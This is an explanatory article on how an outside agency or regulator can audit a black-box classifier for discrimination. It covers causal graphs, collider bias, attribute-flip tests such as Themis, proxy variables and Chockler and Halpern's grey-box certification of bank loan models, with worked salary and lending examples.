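# Auditing a black-box classifier for discrimination with test records and a causal graph

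## What the auditor has, and the causal ideas the audit needs

An audit for discrimination checks whether a system that makes or guides decisions about people treats some of them worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Many of these systems are classifiers, which are programs that take a record of facts about a person and return a label, such as "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay". A company trains its classifier on past cases to find patterns that link facts to results, then runs it on new people. The company can inspect every stage of this process, but an outside auditor can often do little more than send records to the finished program and read the labels it returns.

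*Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a public agency auditing a company's classifier, which uses a person's race, education and suburb to predict whether their salary is above $50,000. The agency does not have the company's training data, but it can query the classifier and has some test records of its own. It also has a policy on which facts determine a salary, expressed as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. It may also have public statistics, such as census figures on how many people live in each suburb. The paper's proposed method, the unbiased situation test, needs only these materials.

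The agency also lacks a population sample, meaning records that represent the people on whom the company uses the classifier. Such a sample is expensive to collect. The agency's test records cannot replace it, because the people who bring a case to an agency are likely to be those who received unfair treatment. If 40 of 100 complainants' records show unequal treatment, the agency cannot conclude that 40% of all the people the company scores are treated unequally.

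The outcome, Y, is whether a person actually earns more than $50,000, and the prediction, Ŷ, is the classifier's output. The agency's graph describes how Y comes about, whereas every input to the classifier is a cause of Ŷ. For example, suburb is an effect of Y, because a high salary lets a person move somewhere expensive, but it is a cause of Ŷ, because the classifier uses it as an input. Xu and colleagues define their measure of fairness for Y and then replace Y with Ŷ for the audit. Since Y and Ŷ have different causes, a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

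### Three questions an audit may ask

An auditor might first want to know whether the model uses the protected attribute itself. This attribute, A, is the characteristic on which decisions may not lawfully depend, here race. The model uses A if changing only A changes its answer for some record. Recorded decisions alone cannot settle this, because no criterion computed from observed data can determine whether A influences a predictor directly, as *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) shows. An auditor who can query the model can run an experiment by changing only A in a record and comparing the answers.

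A model can pass that check and still put a group at a disadvantage through its other inputs. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with six highly educated people in two suburbs, here called North and South. The classifier predicts a salary above $50,000 for everyone in North and for nobody in South. Two of the three white people live in North, but only one of the three black people does, so the white people get the favourable prediction twice as often. The classifier already ignores race, so deleting race from the inputs would not change its predictions. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) makes the same point about lending, where ZIP codes, surnames or occupations can carry the information that the lender has removed.

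The model may also repeat discrimination already present in the outcomes it learnt from. Suppose employers paid black workers less than white workers with the same schooling. A classifier that predicted every salary correctly would predict lower salaries for those black workers, and its accuracy would not justify them. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, describe data from a biased world as reflecting that bias, which an algorithm may copy or amplify. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) applies the same measure separately to the causal process in the world, a dataset drawn from it, a classifier's predictions across the population, and its predictions on the dataset. An agency without training data or reliable figures on Y can apply the measure only to the predictions. It may find that they differ by race but be unable to tell whether the classifier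 learnt the difference from its training data or introduced it.

### A causal graph of salaries

A slightly larger version of the salary example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Add age to the facts about each person, and suppose the following arrows:

- race → salary
- race → education → salary
- age → education and age → salary
- race → suburb ← salary

The graph is usable because no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so causes always come before effects. The variables with an arrow into salary (race, education and age) are its direct causes, or parents. Suburb is downstream of salary, so it is a descendant of salary.

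Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the graph. The arrow from race to salary stands for every way in which race affects pay other than through education, the only intermediate step in the graph. If the agency had also included occupation, part of that direct effect would have become an effect through occupation. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a drawn arrow still allows the effect to be zero. The agency drew no arrow from suburb to salary, so it is claiming that moving house does not change what anybody earns.

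Education is a mediator because it lies on a causal path from race to salary. Age is a confounder of education and salary because it causes both, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if education had no effect on salary. Suburb is a collider, a common effect where the arrows from race and salary meet. A variable's role depends on the path, so one variable can have several roles. For example, education is a mediator on the path from race to salary but a collider on the path race → education ← age.

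The distinction matters because the analyst should hold a confounder fixed but not a collider. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that failing to hold a confounder fixed can bias a comparison, and so can holding a collider fixed.

In a hypothetical town of 100 black and 100 white residents, race has no effect on salary, and half of each group earn more than $50,000. Being white and earning a high salary each make it easier to live in North.

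| Where the auditor looks | Black residents above $50,000 | White residents above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| North only | 20 of 25 (80%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| South only | 30 of 75 (40%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Within either suburb, black residents seem to have higher salaries than white residents, although nobody has favoured them. Being white and earning a high salary each help a person get into North, so a black resident there very probably had a high salary. The same selection lowers the average white salary in South, because white residents who earned well have mostly left. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives a medical example in which ear and throat infections are independent in general, but a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection.

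In an audit, the false pattern could hide a true one. If employers in the town did underpay black workers, the apparent advantage within each suburb would offset some or all of the pay gap. Xu and colleagues call this error collider bias. An auditor who compares only people from the same suburb makes this error, even though the comparison seems careful.

### Seeing a value and setting it

The same town shows why causal work needs its own notation. Of the 85 people who live in North, 60 earn more than $50,000, or 71%. We write this as P(Y = 1 | suburb = North) = 0.71, where Y = 1 means a salary above $50,000 and the vertical bar means "among those with". Now suppose the town moved everyone to North. Salaries would stay the same, since suburb has no effect on them, and the share earning more than $50,000 would be 50%. We write this as P(Y = 1 | do(suburb = North)) = 0.50. The first probability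 describes people who already live in North, so it also reflects whatever led them to live there. The do() operation removes that influence by setting the suburb regardless of its causes, and it leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

For the protected attribute A, P(Y = 1 | A = a) is the rate of Y = 1 among people who have the value a, and P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) is the rate if everyone had it. In the salary graph no arrow points into race, so the two are equal. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* reports a similar equality. Its causal measure, the difference in rates between setting A one way for everybody and setting it the other way, equals the observed difference in rates. This equality does not hold in every graph. For example, if disability is the protected attribute and employment is the outcome, the observed gap mixes the effect of disability with the effect of age, because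 older people are more often disabled and less often in work, whatever employers do.

Auditors often want to go further and set the other variables as well. Xu and colleagues build their fairness score on the controlled direct effect, which for a person with the facts x is

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), do(X = x)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), do(X = x)),

where X stands for all variables other than A and Y. It describes an ideal experiment that switches race and clamps everything else. With Y in the formula, no one can perform that experiment. With Ŷ in its place the auditor can come close, because a record is easy to edit. But typing another race into a record leaves the person's education untouched, and the graph has an arrow from race to education. Editing a field and imagining the person's life with another race are separate operations.

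### What structural equations add

A graph shows which variables directly affect each variable, but not how they determine its value. Structural equations specify this by expressing each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved remainder, usually written U, which stands for luck, talent and whatever else the graph leaves out. For salary, the equation has the form Y = f(race, education, age, U).

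Not knowing the equation for salary matters most for questions about one person. Suppose that among workers of the same age and education, half of each race earns a high salary, meaning more than $50,000. Let U be the toss of a fair coin for each worker. Under one possible equation, workers of either race earn a high salary on heads and a low one on tails. Under another, white workers earn a high salary only on heads, and black workers only on tails. Both equations fit the graph and give a rate of 50% for each race, whether the analyst observes race or sets it, so no amount of data on rates can distinguish them. But a black worker with a high salary would, had she been white, have earned a high salary under the first equation and a low one under the second.

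The second equation is contrived, but a milder version, in which employers reward different traits in different groups, would cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues avoid definitions of fairness that depend on what would have happened to a particular person, because those definitions require the full causal model and background knowledge that the agency lacks. An auditor who wants to apply them anyway must add assumptions to the graph, and the result is only as reliable as those assumptions.

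### Direct and indirect discrimination, one person and a group

The law also distinguishes using A from harming a group by another route. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on those grounds than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" are useful to an auditor because they allow comparison with a hypothetical person. Indirect discrimination is an apparently neutral practice that puts people of some origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

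Plečko and Bareinboim translate the two doctrines into causal terms. Disparate treatment rules out a direct effect of A on the decision. Disparate impact, in its most extreme form, rules out any effect, but exceptions for business necessity can permit some. In their example, men applying to the University of California, Berkeley, were 14% more likely to get in than women. But applicants also chose their departments, and a university may perhaps rely on that choice even where it may not consider gender. The overall gap does not show whether it arose directly from gender or through department choice. According to *PopResume* (2026), liability in American employment cases depends on whether a disparity arises through permissible or impermissible pathways.

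The doctrines are harder to separate in practice, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* observes that a model trained on close substitutes for race can arguably count as disparate treatment, even if it never reads race. Which doctrine applies is also in dispute in American lending. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule's effective date was July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Two organisations sued over it on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An auditor can measure an indirect effect whichever doctrine applies, but what a regulator may do with the result depends on the statute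 and the rules in force at the time.

A finding can also concern one person or a group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, traces individual fairness to the principle that similar people should be treated similarly, whereas group fairness compares aggregate figures. One common group criterion, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups and can be checked with only A and Ŷ. Another, equalised odds, requires equal error rates, so checking it also takes Y, which an agency may not have.

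Group-level and individual-level results can't substitute for each other. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the aggregate looks even while individuals are treated unequally. Conversely, a record whose label changes when race changes is evidence about that record, but little evidence of how often the same thing happens. To estimate a rate, the agency has to know how common such records are among the people the company scores, which it can't learn from a file of complaints.

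## Changing only the protected attribute and asking the model again

The simplest test for discrimination is the attribute-flip test, which Xu and colleagues call the naive situation test. An auditor sends the classifier f a record with protected attribute a and other inputs x, changes only a to another value a′, sends the record again, and compares f(a, x) with f(a′, x). The auditor checks whether the label changed or, if the classifier returns a probability, calculates the difference.

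Suppose a classifier gives a white applicant a 62% chance of earning more than $50,000, and 55% after the auditor changes only the race field. The 7-percentage-point difference is exactly the controlled direct effect of the race input on Ŷ for that record. Because the auditor sets every input, no confounder can distort the comparison, so the test needs no causal graph, training data or population sample.

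One changed label proves that the classifier uses A, as long as it always returns the same label for the same record. If its labels vary at random, the auditor has to repeat each query and compare averages. An unchanged label doesn't prove that the classifier ignores A, because it may use A for other records, or its probability may have changed without crossing the cut-off between the two labels.

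The idea comes from tests of employers, in which researchers send two applicants with matching qualifications but different races to apply for the same job. For a study published in 1991, the Urban Institute sent pairs of black and white men to apply for 476 jobs advertised in Washington and Chicago. White applicants were three times as likely to receive an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*. Bendick (2007), in *Situation Testing for Employment Discrimination in the United States of America*, counts more than 30 such studies over a decade, covering race, gender, age and other grounds. They typically found that 20% to 40% of employers discriminated.

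Software can make two records identical except for the protected attribute, whereas two human testers always differ in something besides race. But the flip test changes only one field, while an employer who meets a tester reacts to the whole person, including accent or dress. The researchers also applied for real vacancies, so their rates describe employers, while a rate computed from an agency's test records describes only those records.

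### Themis and the search for changed answers

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, an early program that automates this test. The user supplies the software to be tested and a schema, which lists the input fields and their allowed values. Themis fills in the fields at random, varies the protected attribute and compares the answers. Its causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which some other value of the protected attribute changes the answer. Its group discrimination score is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of favourable answers across groups.

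Themis keeps sampling until z√(p(1 − p)/r) falls below a chosen margin of error, where p is the share found so far, r is the number of random records and z depends on the confidence level. For 99% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this takes at most 664 records. The number of possible inputs can be far larger. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, mention a dataset whose 19 fields allow 4.13 × 10¹⁵ different records.

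Galhotra and colleagues tested twenty instances of eight systems that predicted income from census data or creditworthiness from German credit data. Twelve instances came from research on avoiding discrimination by race or gender. The most striking results came from two versions of a decision tree that they trained on the census data. A decision tree is a classifier that sorts records by a series of questions.

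| Version of the decision tree | Race: group score | Race: causal score | Gender: group score | Gender: causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid gender discrimination | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Trained to avoid race discrimination | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |

In the first version, men and women received favourable answers at almost the same rate, yet changing gender changed the answer for 11.27% of records. The changes ran in opposite directions, and the figures imply that roughly 5.9% of records did better with one gender and 5.4% with the other. Training had evened out the overall rates without stopping the tree from using gender. The tree's race score was 38.40%.

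These percentages are less precise than they look. In an exact calculation, the group score can never exceed the causal score, but in several of the published results it does, by up to 1.7 points, presumably because of sampling error. Galhotra and colleagues describe the 11% as a share of "individuals", although Themis generated the records artificially. Real applicants are not spread evenly over every combination of age, job and schooling, so the rate among them could be much higher or lower. Themis can instead calculate the scores from a supplied set of records, but the result is only as representative as that set.

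Themis can also search for every combination of attributes whose score exceeds a threshold. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of fields, Themis skips every larger set that contains one already found to exceed the threshold. The larger set must exceed it too. For example, if changing race alone changes the answer for 80% of records, then changing race, gender or both must do so for at least 80%. With a threshold of 75%, this pruning cut the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average, and for the group score by 2,849. A few extreme cases dominate those averages. One system needed 457 tests instead of 215,000, while another still needed 200,528 out of 235,625.

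Later tools focus on finding as many changed answers as possible. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents a method for models that combine many decision trees. The method found 653.6 times as many cases as Themis on average, in 50 seconds rather than an hour. On one credit model it found 999,987 cases of different treatment by age, even though the model scored 0.9996 on the paper's fairness measure, where higher is fairer. A large count can come from a very small share of the possible inputs, so an auditor should not read it as a rate.

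Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, uses a causal graph to guide the search. It picks the input most closely tied to the protected attribute, such as marital status for age, and keeps both varied while it alters the rest. It improved existing search tools in 1,209 of 1,296 experimental cases. However, it builds the graph from training data, which an outside auditor lacks. It also counts pairs of records that differ in both age and marital status, so some of its additional cases are not strict attribute flips.

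### Whether the changes favour one group

An auditor who finds that some answers changed may want to know whether the changes mostly hurt one group. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on US National Institute of Justice data to predict whether released prisoners would reoffend, then switched each person's recorded race. The published tables cover 10,949 white and 14,801 black people. Below, "better" means the switch changed the prediction from reoffending to not reoffending, and "worse" means the reverse.

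| Model | White people, recorded as black | Black people, recorded as white |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 better, 15 worse | 27 better, 14 worse |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 better, 0 worse | 0 better, 354 worse |
| Random forest | 136 better, 153 worse | 208 better, 184 worse |
| Gradient boosting | 230 better, 48 worse | 84 better, 355 worse |

Joshi applies McNemar's test, which uses only the people whose prediction changed. If the switch favoured neither race, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability of getting a split at least as lopsided as the observed one under that assumption. For the random forest, the splits are close to even, and the p-values of 0.332 and 0.236 are far above the usual 0.05 threshold.

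The random forest changed its prediction for 681 people (2.6%) when only their race changed. McNemar's test can't show that the model ignores race, because it measures whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other, not how many there are in total. If the rule forbids any use of race, the auditor should report the 681 changed predictions. The balance between the two directions matters if the complaint is that race systematically hurts one group.

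Most of the lopsided results favoured being recorded as black, and Joshi concludes that those models may be practising "reverse discrimination". The logistic regression result for black people was in the opposite direction, with 27 outcomes improving and 14 worsening. Joshi reports a p-value of 0.0516, just short of significance, but the formula in the paper gives 0.044. Even 0.044 is weak evidence, because this was one of eight tests.

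Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, compare the whole distribution of predictions before and after a change to A. Their statistic runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, and the auditor chooses how large a value to tolerate. They suggest 0 for race, up to 0.1 for gender and more for age. They tried the method on three kinds of neural network with data on students and obesity, and on larger sets of 32,581 borrowers and 29,672 face images. In each case they removed the attributes that failed the test and retrained the model. On the student and obesity data, a tolerance of 0 or 0.1 gave models about as fair as those trained without any sensitive attributes, while a tolerance of 0.3 left them about as unfair as those trained with all of them. The face experiment is weak evidence about protected groups, since its "sensitive attributes" were emotions such as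 fear and disgust.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out here too. The decision tree that changed 11.27% of its answers when gender changed could pass at any tolerance above zero, because its overall rates barely moved. The tolerance is also looser than it looks, because for yes-or-no predictions the statistic can't exceed the square of the gap between the two rates of favourable answers. If changing race cut the rate of favourable answers from 60% to 30%, the statistic would be at most 0.09, and the model would pass at a tolerance of 0.1.

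### Records that describe nobody

Changing one field can produce a record that no real person would have. Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, describe a black male cleaner who works 80 hours a week and whose relationship field reads "husband". Their model predicted that he earned more than $50,000, but it predicted less when they changed his sex to female. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the higher prediction returned. The model had reacted to the combination of "female" and "husband", which would rarely, if ever, have appeared in its training data.

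To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues picked 100 flip tests at random and checked by hand whether the verdict stayed the same after the related fields were adjusted. The plain flip test wrongly flagged 20.4% of the harmless cases and missed 27.5% of the discriminatory ones. These rates are rough, since they are consistent with just 10 errors among 49 cases and 14 among 51. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of which fields should change with sex.

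*Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey that shares its title with the Themis paper, notes that most automated tools generate pairs of records that differ only in sensitive attributes, without guaranteeing that the records are natural. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) also warns of unrealistic tests and false positives.

The changed answer for the female "husband" proves that the program uses the sex field, but it is poor evidence that the program would treat an actual woman worse. An agency that starts from real test records is more likely to get plausible pairs than a tool that invents both records, though it should still check for fields that contradict the new value of A.

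### Models that pass because other inputs do the work

A classifier that never receives the protected attribute A passes every flip test, because its input has no field to change. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) describes a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience, both of which are correlated with gender in the example's data. An auditor cannot flip gender in this model's input, but the model may still treat men and women very differently.

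*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much changing only the protected attribute can miss. Its example is a hiring program that uses a college's rank, where a lower number is better, and years of experience. The program hires anyone whose college ranks 5 or better, and anyone whose score, experience minus college rank, is above −5. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the rank. An applicant with 12 years of experience and a college ranked 15 scores −3 and is hired. Adding 5 to the rank lowers the score to −8, and the program rejects the applicant.

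Changing only ethnicity would never alter a decision, because the program does not read it. When Akash and colleagues changed ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, 2,250 of 30,000 decisions changed. They could make this adjustment because they had the formula linking ethnicity to rank. An agency with only a causal graph would know that ethnicity affects rank, but not that the difference is 5 places.

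Even when a model does use A, the flip test can point in the opposite direction from the overall gap. In Joshi's linear discriminant analysis, all 619 predictions that changed were more favourable when the person was recorded as black. Yet the model predicted no reoffending for 38.9% of white people and 34.0% of black people, a gap of 4.9 points. Joshi's tables imply that the gap would be 7.3 points if everyone had the same recorded race, whether black or white. The other inputs, which include prior arrests and supervision risk scores, produce that larger gap, and the race field narrows it. An auditor who ran only the flip test would have concluded that the model favoured black people. Whether the 7.3 points are unfair depends on which of those inputs the model may legitimately use.

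Xu and colleagues' two-suburb example shows the same problem on a small scale. The last column gives the prediction after the auditor changes the race in the test record.

| Race | Education | Suburb | Predicted salary | After changing race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | High | North | Above $50,000 | Above $50,000 |
| Black | High | North | Above $50,000 | Above $50,000 |
| White | High | North | Above $50,000 | Above $50,000 |
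| Black | High | South | $50,000 or less | $50,000 or less |
| Black | High | South | $50,000 or less | $50,000 or less |
| White | High | South | $50,000 or less | $50,000 or less |

No prediction changes, so the flip test labels every row "fair", even though the classifier predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white people and only one third of the equally educated black people. Xu and colleagues call this an incorrect detection and attribute it to collider bias, because the test compares people only within a suburb.

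The flip test correctly shows that the race field has no effect on these six predictions, but the agency's question is broader. The agency objects that suburb decides every prediction, although according to its own policy, suburb has no influence on what a person earns. To address this, the auditor has to average over suburb instead of holding it fixed. Whether the gap then appears depends on how much weight each suburb gets for each race.

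## Proxies, and the inputs a regulator permits

A proxy is an input that carries information about the protected attribute, as suburb does for race in the salary example. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two examples for gender. A name on a résumé can reveal it alone, and a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of visits. A classifier that does not receive the attribute can still act on it through a proxy, even if nobody intends it to. If white people earned more in the company's past cases, a program that searches for patterns linked to salary will give weight to whatever distinguishes white people from black people.

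Almost every useful input is a proxy to some degree, so a regulator cannot forbid them all. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result is associated with race, but it would be odd to say that someone using it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using it as a stand-in for race. Credit scores also differ between groups, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports that lenders are still allowed to use them.

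Before any test, the regulator has to decide which inputs a model may use despite their link to the protected attribute. These are the permitted variables. In Xu and colleagues' two-suburb example, suburb determines every prediction, so the predictions are acceptable if the regulator permits suburb and discriminatory if it doesn't. Querying the model cannot settle which ruling is right. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) calls the choice a normative policy decision and recommends putting it in writing so that people can contest it.

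### A bank that discloses its inputs

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes how a regulator could certify a bank's loan software. The bank may keep its model secret, but it must disclose what data it collects about applicants, which inputs the model receives, and the rule that turns the data into those inputs. The regulator can also query the model. Chockler and Halpern call this a "grey box". It gives the regulator more information than Xu and colleagues' agency has, because the company doesn't have to tell that agency how it computes the model's inputs.

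The rule matters because a harmless-looking input can hide a protected attribute. Suppose the regulator permits salary and lets the bank convert all salaries into one internal currency. During the conversion, the bank replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women, so a salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The model can then base its decision entirely on gender while appearing to use only salary.

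To have an input permitted, the bank must show a business necessity, for example that it could not lend at all without considering salary. Chockler and Halpern borrow a harder example, in which a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because those graduates have done best in the past. This preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether the government may use university rank, and expect that such rulings could end up in court. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers call permitted variables "business necessities" or "resolving variables".

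### The same decision for every applicant

Chockler and Halpern call a system fair if changing the protected attributes never changes the decision while the permitted inputs stay fixed. To check one applicant, the regulator would:

1. run the applicant's data through the bank's rule, send the resulting inputs to the model and note the decision;
2. change only the protected attributes in the data and run the rule again;
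3. restore the permitted inputs to their original values, send the new inputs to the model and compare the decisions.

This test can also change an input that the regulator has not permitted, if the bank's rule computes that input from the protected attribute. The attribute-flip test holds such an input fixed.

Other causal definitions require only that the probability of a favourable decision stays the same, because they are designed for an analyst who knows only how likely each set of circumstances is. A regulator who knows every input can compare individual decisions. This comparison reveals changes that cancel out in the overall approval rate, like those in the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested. Chockler and Halpern would reject such a system, because they want it to be fair to each applicant.

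Permitting an input can also make a fair system unfair. In one example, a bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, and every man has a high salary and high impulsivity, so the bank approves everyone.

| Record | Salary | Impulsivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Low | Low | Approve |
| Man | High | High | Approve |
| Woman changed to man, salary held fixed | Low | High | Refuse |

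If the regulator permits neither input, changing a woman's recorded gender produces the second row, and the system passes. If the regulator permits salary, the same change produces the third row, and the system fails.

The third row describes a man with a low salary, which is impossible under the bank's rule. If a regulator excludes impossible records, an audit can miss real discrimination. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. If an employer there refuses every woman a bonus, an auditor can't expose this for a woman who took the leave by comparing her with a man who matches her in every other detail, because no such man can exist. Cooper and Bousdira instead check whether the decision has a sufficient reason that leaves out the protected attribute.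 Here the only reason is that she is a woman, so the decision is unfair.

### Inputs that reveal the protected attribute

Chockler and Halpern's fairness check can miss a proxy that the bank obtains separately. Suppose the bank learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion affects which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's data lists the holidays as a separate entry, so they stay the same when the regulator changes the applicant's recorded religion.

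Some proxies are not effects of the protected attribute, even in the real world. The religion of an applicant's parents is a good predictor of the applicant's own, but it is a cause rather than an effect. In other cases, neither the proxy nor the attribute causes the other. Tschantz considers an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both cheaper to insure and more willing to gather carts.

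Chockler and Halpern therefore add a statistical check. Write L for a set of permitted inputs and W for a set of inputs that the regulator has not permitted. The system has no forbidden proxies if

|P(A = a | L = l) − P(A = a | W = w, L = l)| / sd(A) < ε.

The first probability is the share of applicants with the protected value a among those with the permitted values l. The second is the share among those who also have the values w. If the two differ, W carries information about A that L does not. The standard deviation sd(A) puts the difference on a common scale, and the regulator chooses the tolerance ε. The condition must hold for every set of inputs and every combination of values that is common enough among applicants to give a reliable estimate. The regulator can merge values, such as by grouping ages 30 to 40.

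Checking combinations matters because two inputs may predict gender well together even if neither does so alone. In Chockler and Halpern's example, men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. The hypothetical figures below are for 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group have a high salary, and half own a pet.

| Applicants | Men | Women | Share who are men |
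|---|---|---|---|
| High salary, pet | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| High salary, no pet | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Low salary, pet | 5 | 25 | 17% |
| Low salary, no pet | 45 | 25 | 64% |

Half of pet owners are men, and so are half of people with high salaries. But among people with a high salary and no pet, only 17% are men. If the regulator permits salary but not pet ownership, the difference is 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33. Dividing this by the standard deviation of gender, which is 0.5 when gender is coded as 0 or 1, gives 0.67, so the bank would fail at any tolerance below 0.67.

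The test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* examines one input at a time, so it would miss this pair. The paper does address how to set a threshold for groups of different sizes. Suppose a lender calls an input a proxy when at least 95% of the people with a particular value of it belong to the group. If the group makes up half the population, that value must be at least 19 times as common among members as among other people. If the group makes up 3%, it must be at least about 614 times as common. The paper proposes using the same ratio for all groups instead. With a ratio of 19, the threshold for the 3% group falls to 37%.

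### How much checking is feasible

Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair to every possible applicant is co-NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a counterexample is quick to verify, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples quickly. Trying every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks. For any logical formula with true-or-false variables, they construct a bank whose inputs are those variables and a protected attribute. The bank approves everyone with one value of the attribute, but approves people with the other value only when the formula is true. The bank is therefore fair exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its variables, and deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

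They still expect the problem to be manageable, because the regulator cares only about combinations that occur among real applicants. Checking one applicant means trying each combination of protected values, so two sexes and five ethnic groups would take ten queries. The regulator can repeat this for a large sample.

A sample gives weaker assurance than the definition requires. If no decision changes for 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of applicants are affected, but cannot conclude that none are.

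The proxy check may be harder. Twenty inputs form more than a million subsets, each with many possible values, so some combinations will seem by chance to reveal the protected attribute. Chockler and Halpern believe that machine learning could make the check fast enough, but they leave this to future work. They also worry that the bank's software might find patterns that the regulator's software misses.

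The proxy check also needs a sample of applicants, because its probabilities describe a population. Tschantz points out that an input could be unrelated to a protected attribute worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. Chockler and Halpern propose that the regulator start with the bank's training data and then, once the system is running, request the records of everyone who applies. Xu and colleagues' agency has neither the training data nor these records, so it cannot run the check.

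The sample must also record each applicant's protected attributes. Chockler and Halpern would require the bank to ask for them, but lenders today usually estimate race from details such as surname and address. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that audits based on such estimates can hide real disparities or produce false ones.

### Proxies without a sample

An agency without applicants' records has to rely on what it already knows about how the inputs relate to the protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines proxies relative to such background knowledge, and proves that no proxies exist if that knowledge does not involve the protected attribute. Xu and colleagues' agency gets this knowledge from the causal graph.

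*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* defines a proxy as an effect of A that the analyst chooses to label as one, and a resolving variable as one that A influences in a way the analyst accepts. The paper describes two opposite defaults. The "skeptic" objects to any influence of A on the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, while the "benevolent" view accepts any influence unless it passes through a proxy. If the agency has ruled only on education, the skeptic objects to the classifier's use of suburb and the benevolent view allows it. Chockler and Halpern side with the skeptic, since they forbid an input to act as a proxy unless the regulator permits it.

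Removing a proxy from the inputs may not remove its influence. If living in South adds 20 minutes to the commute, and the company drops suburb but keeps commuting time, the suburb still affects the prediction. A model that keeps both inputs could subtract 20 minutes from the commuting time of people in South, so that moving there would not change the prediction. An auditor who edited only the suburb field would see the prediction change and might wrongly accuse the model of penalising one suburb. To recognise the correction, the auditor would need to know how much living in South adds to the commute, which the graph does not show.

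Xu and colleagues use a simpler rule. If the classifier does not take A as an input, they treat the effects of A as protected attributes. In the two-suburb example, switching the suburb between North and South changes all six predictions, so the audit detects the classifier's reliance on suburb. But race also affects education in the salary graph. Taken literally, the rule would protect education too, although the agency's policy treats it as a legitimate cause of salary. The rule also misses proxies that are not effects of A, such as parents' religion.

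The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) needs no causal graph. The auditor sorts the inputs into merit features and proxies, sets the proxies to the advantaged group's values, and runs the hiring system again to get a new score. This takes two queries per decision. Barach tested the method on a model trained on census data, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for success in hiring. The outcome changed for 8.0% of the 14,653 test records. Only 0.90% of the records changed from rejection to acceptance, so about 7.1% changed from acceptance to rejection, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone the advantaged group's values.

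Reversing all the changed decisions raised women's selection rate from 7.8% to 44.9% of men's, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to merit features such as education and working hours, which correlate with the protected attributes.

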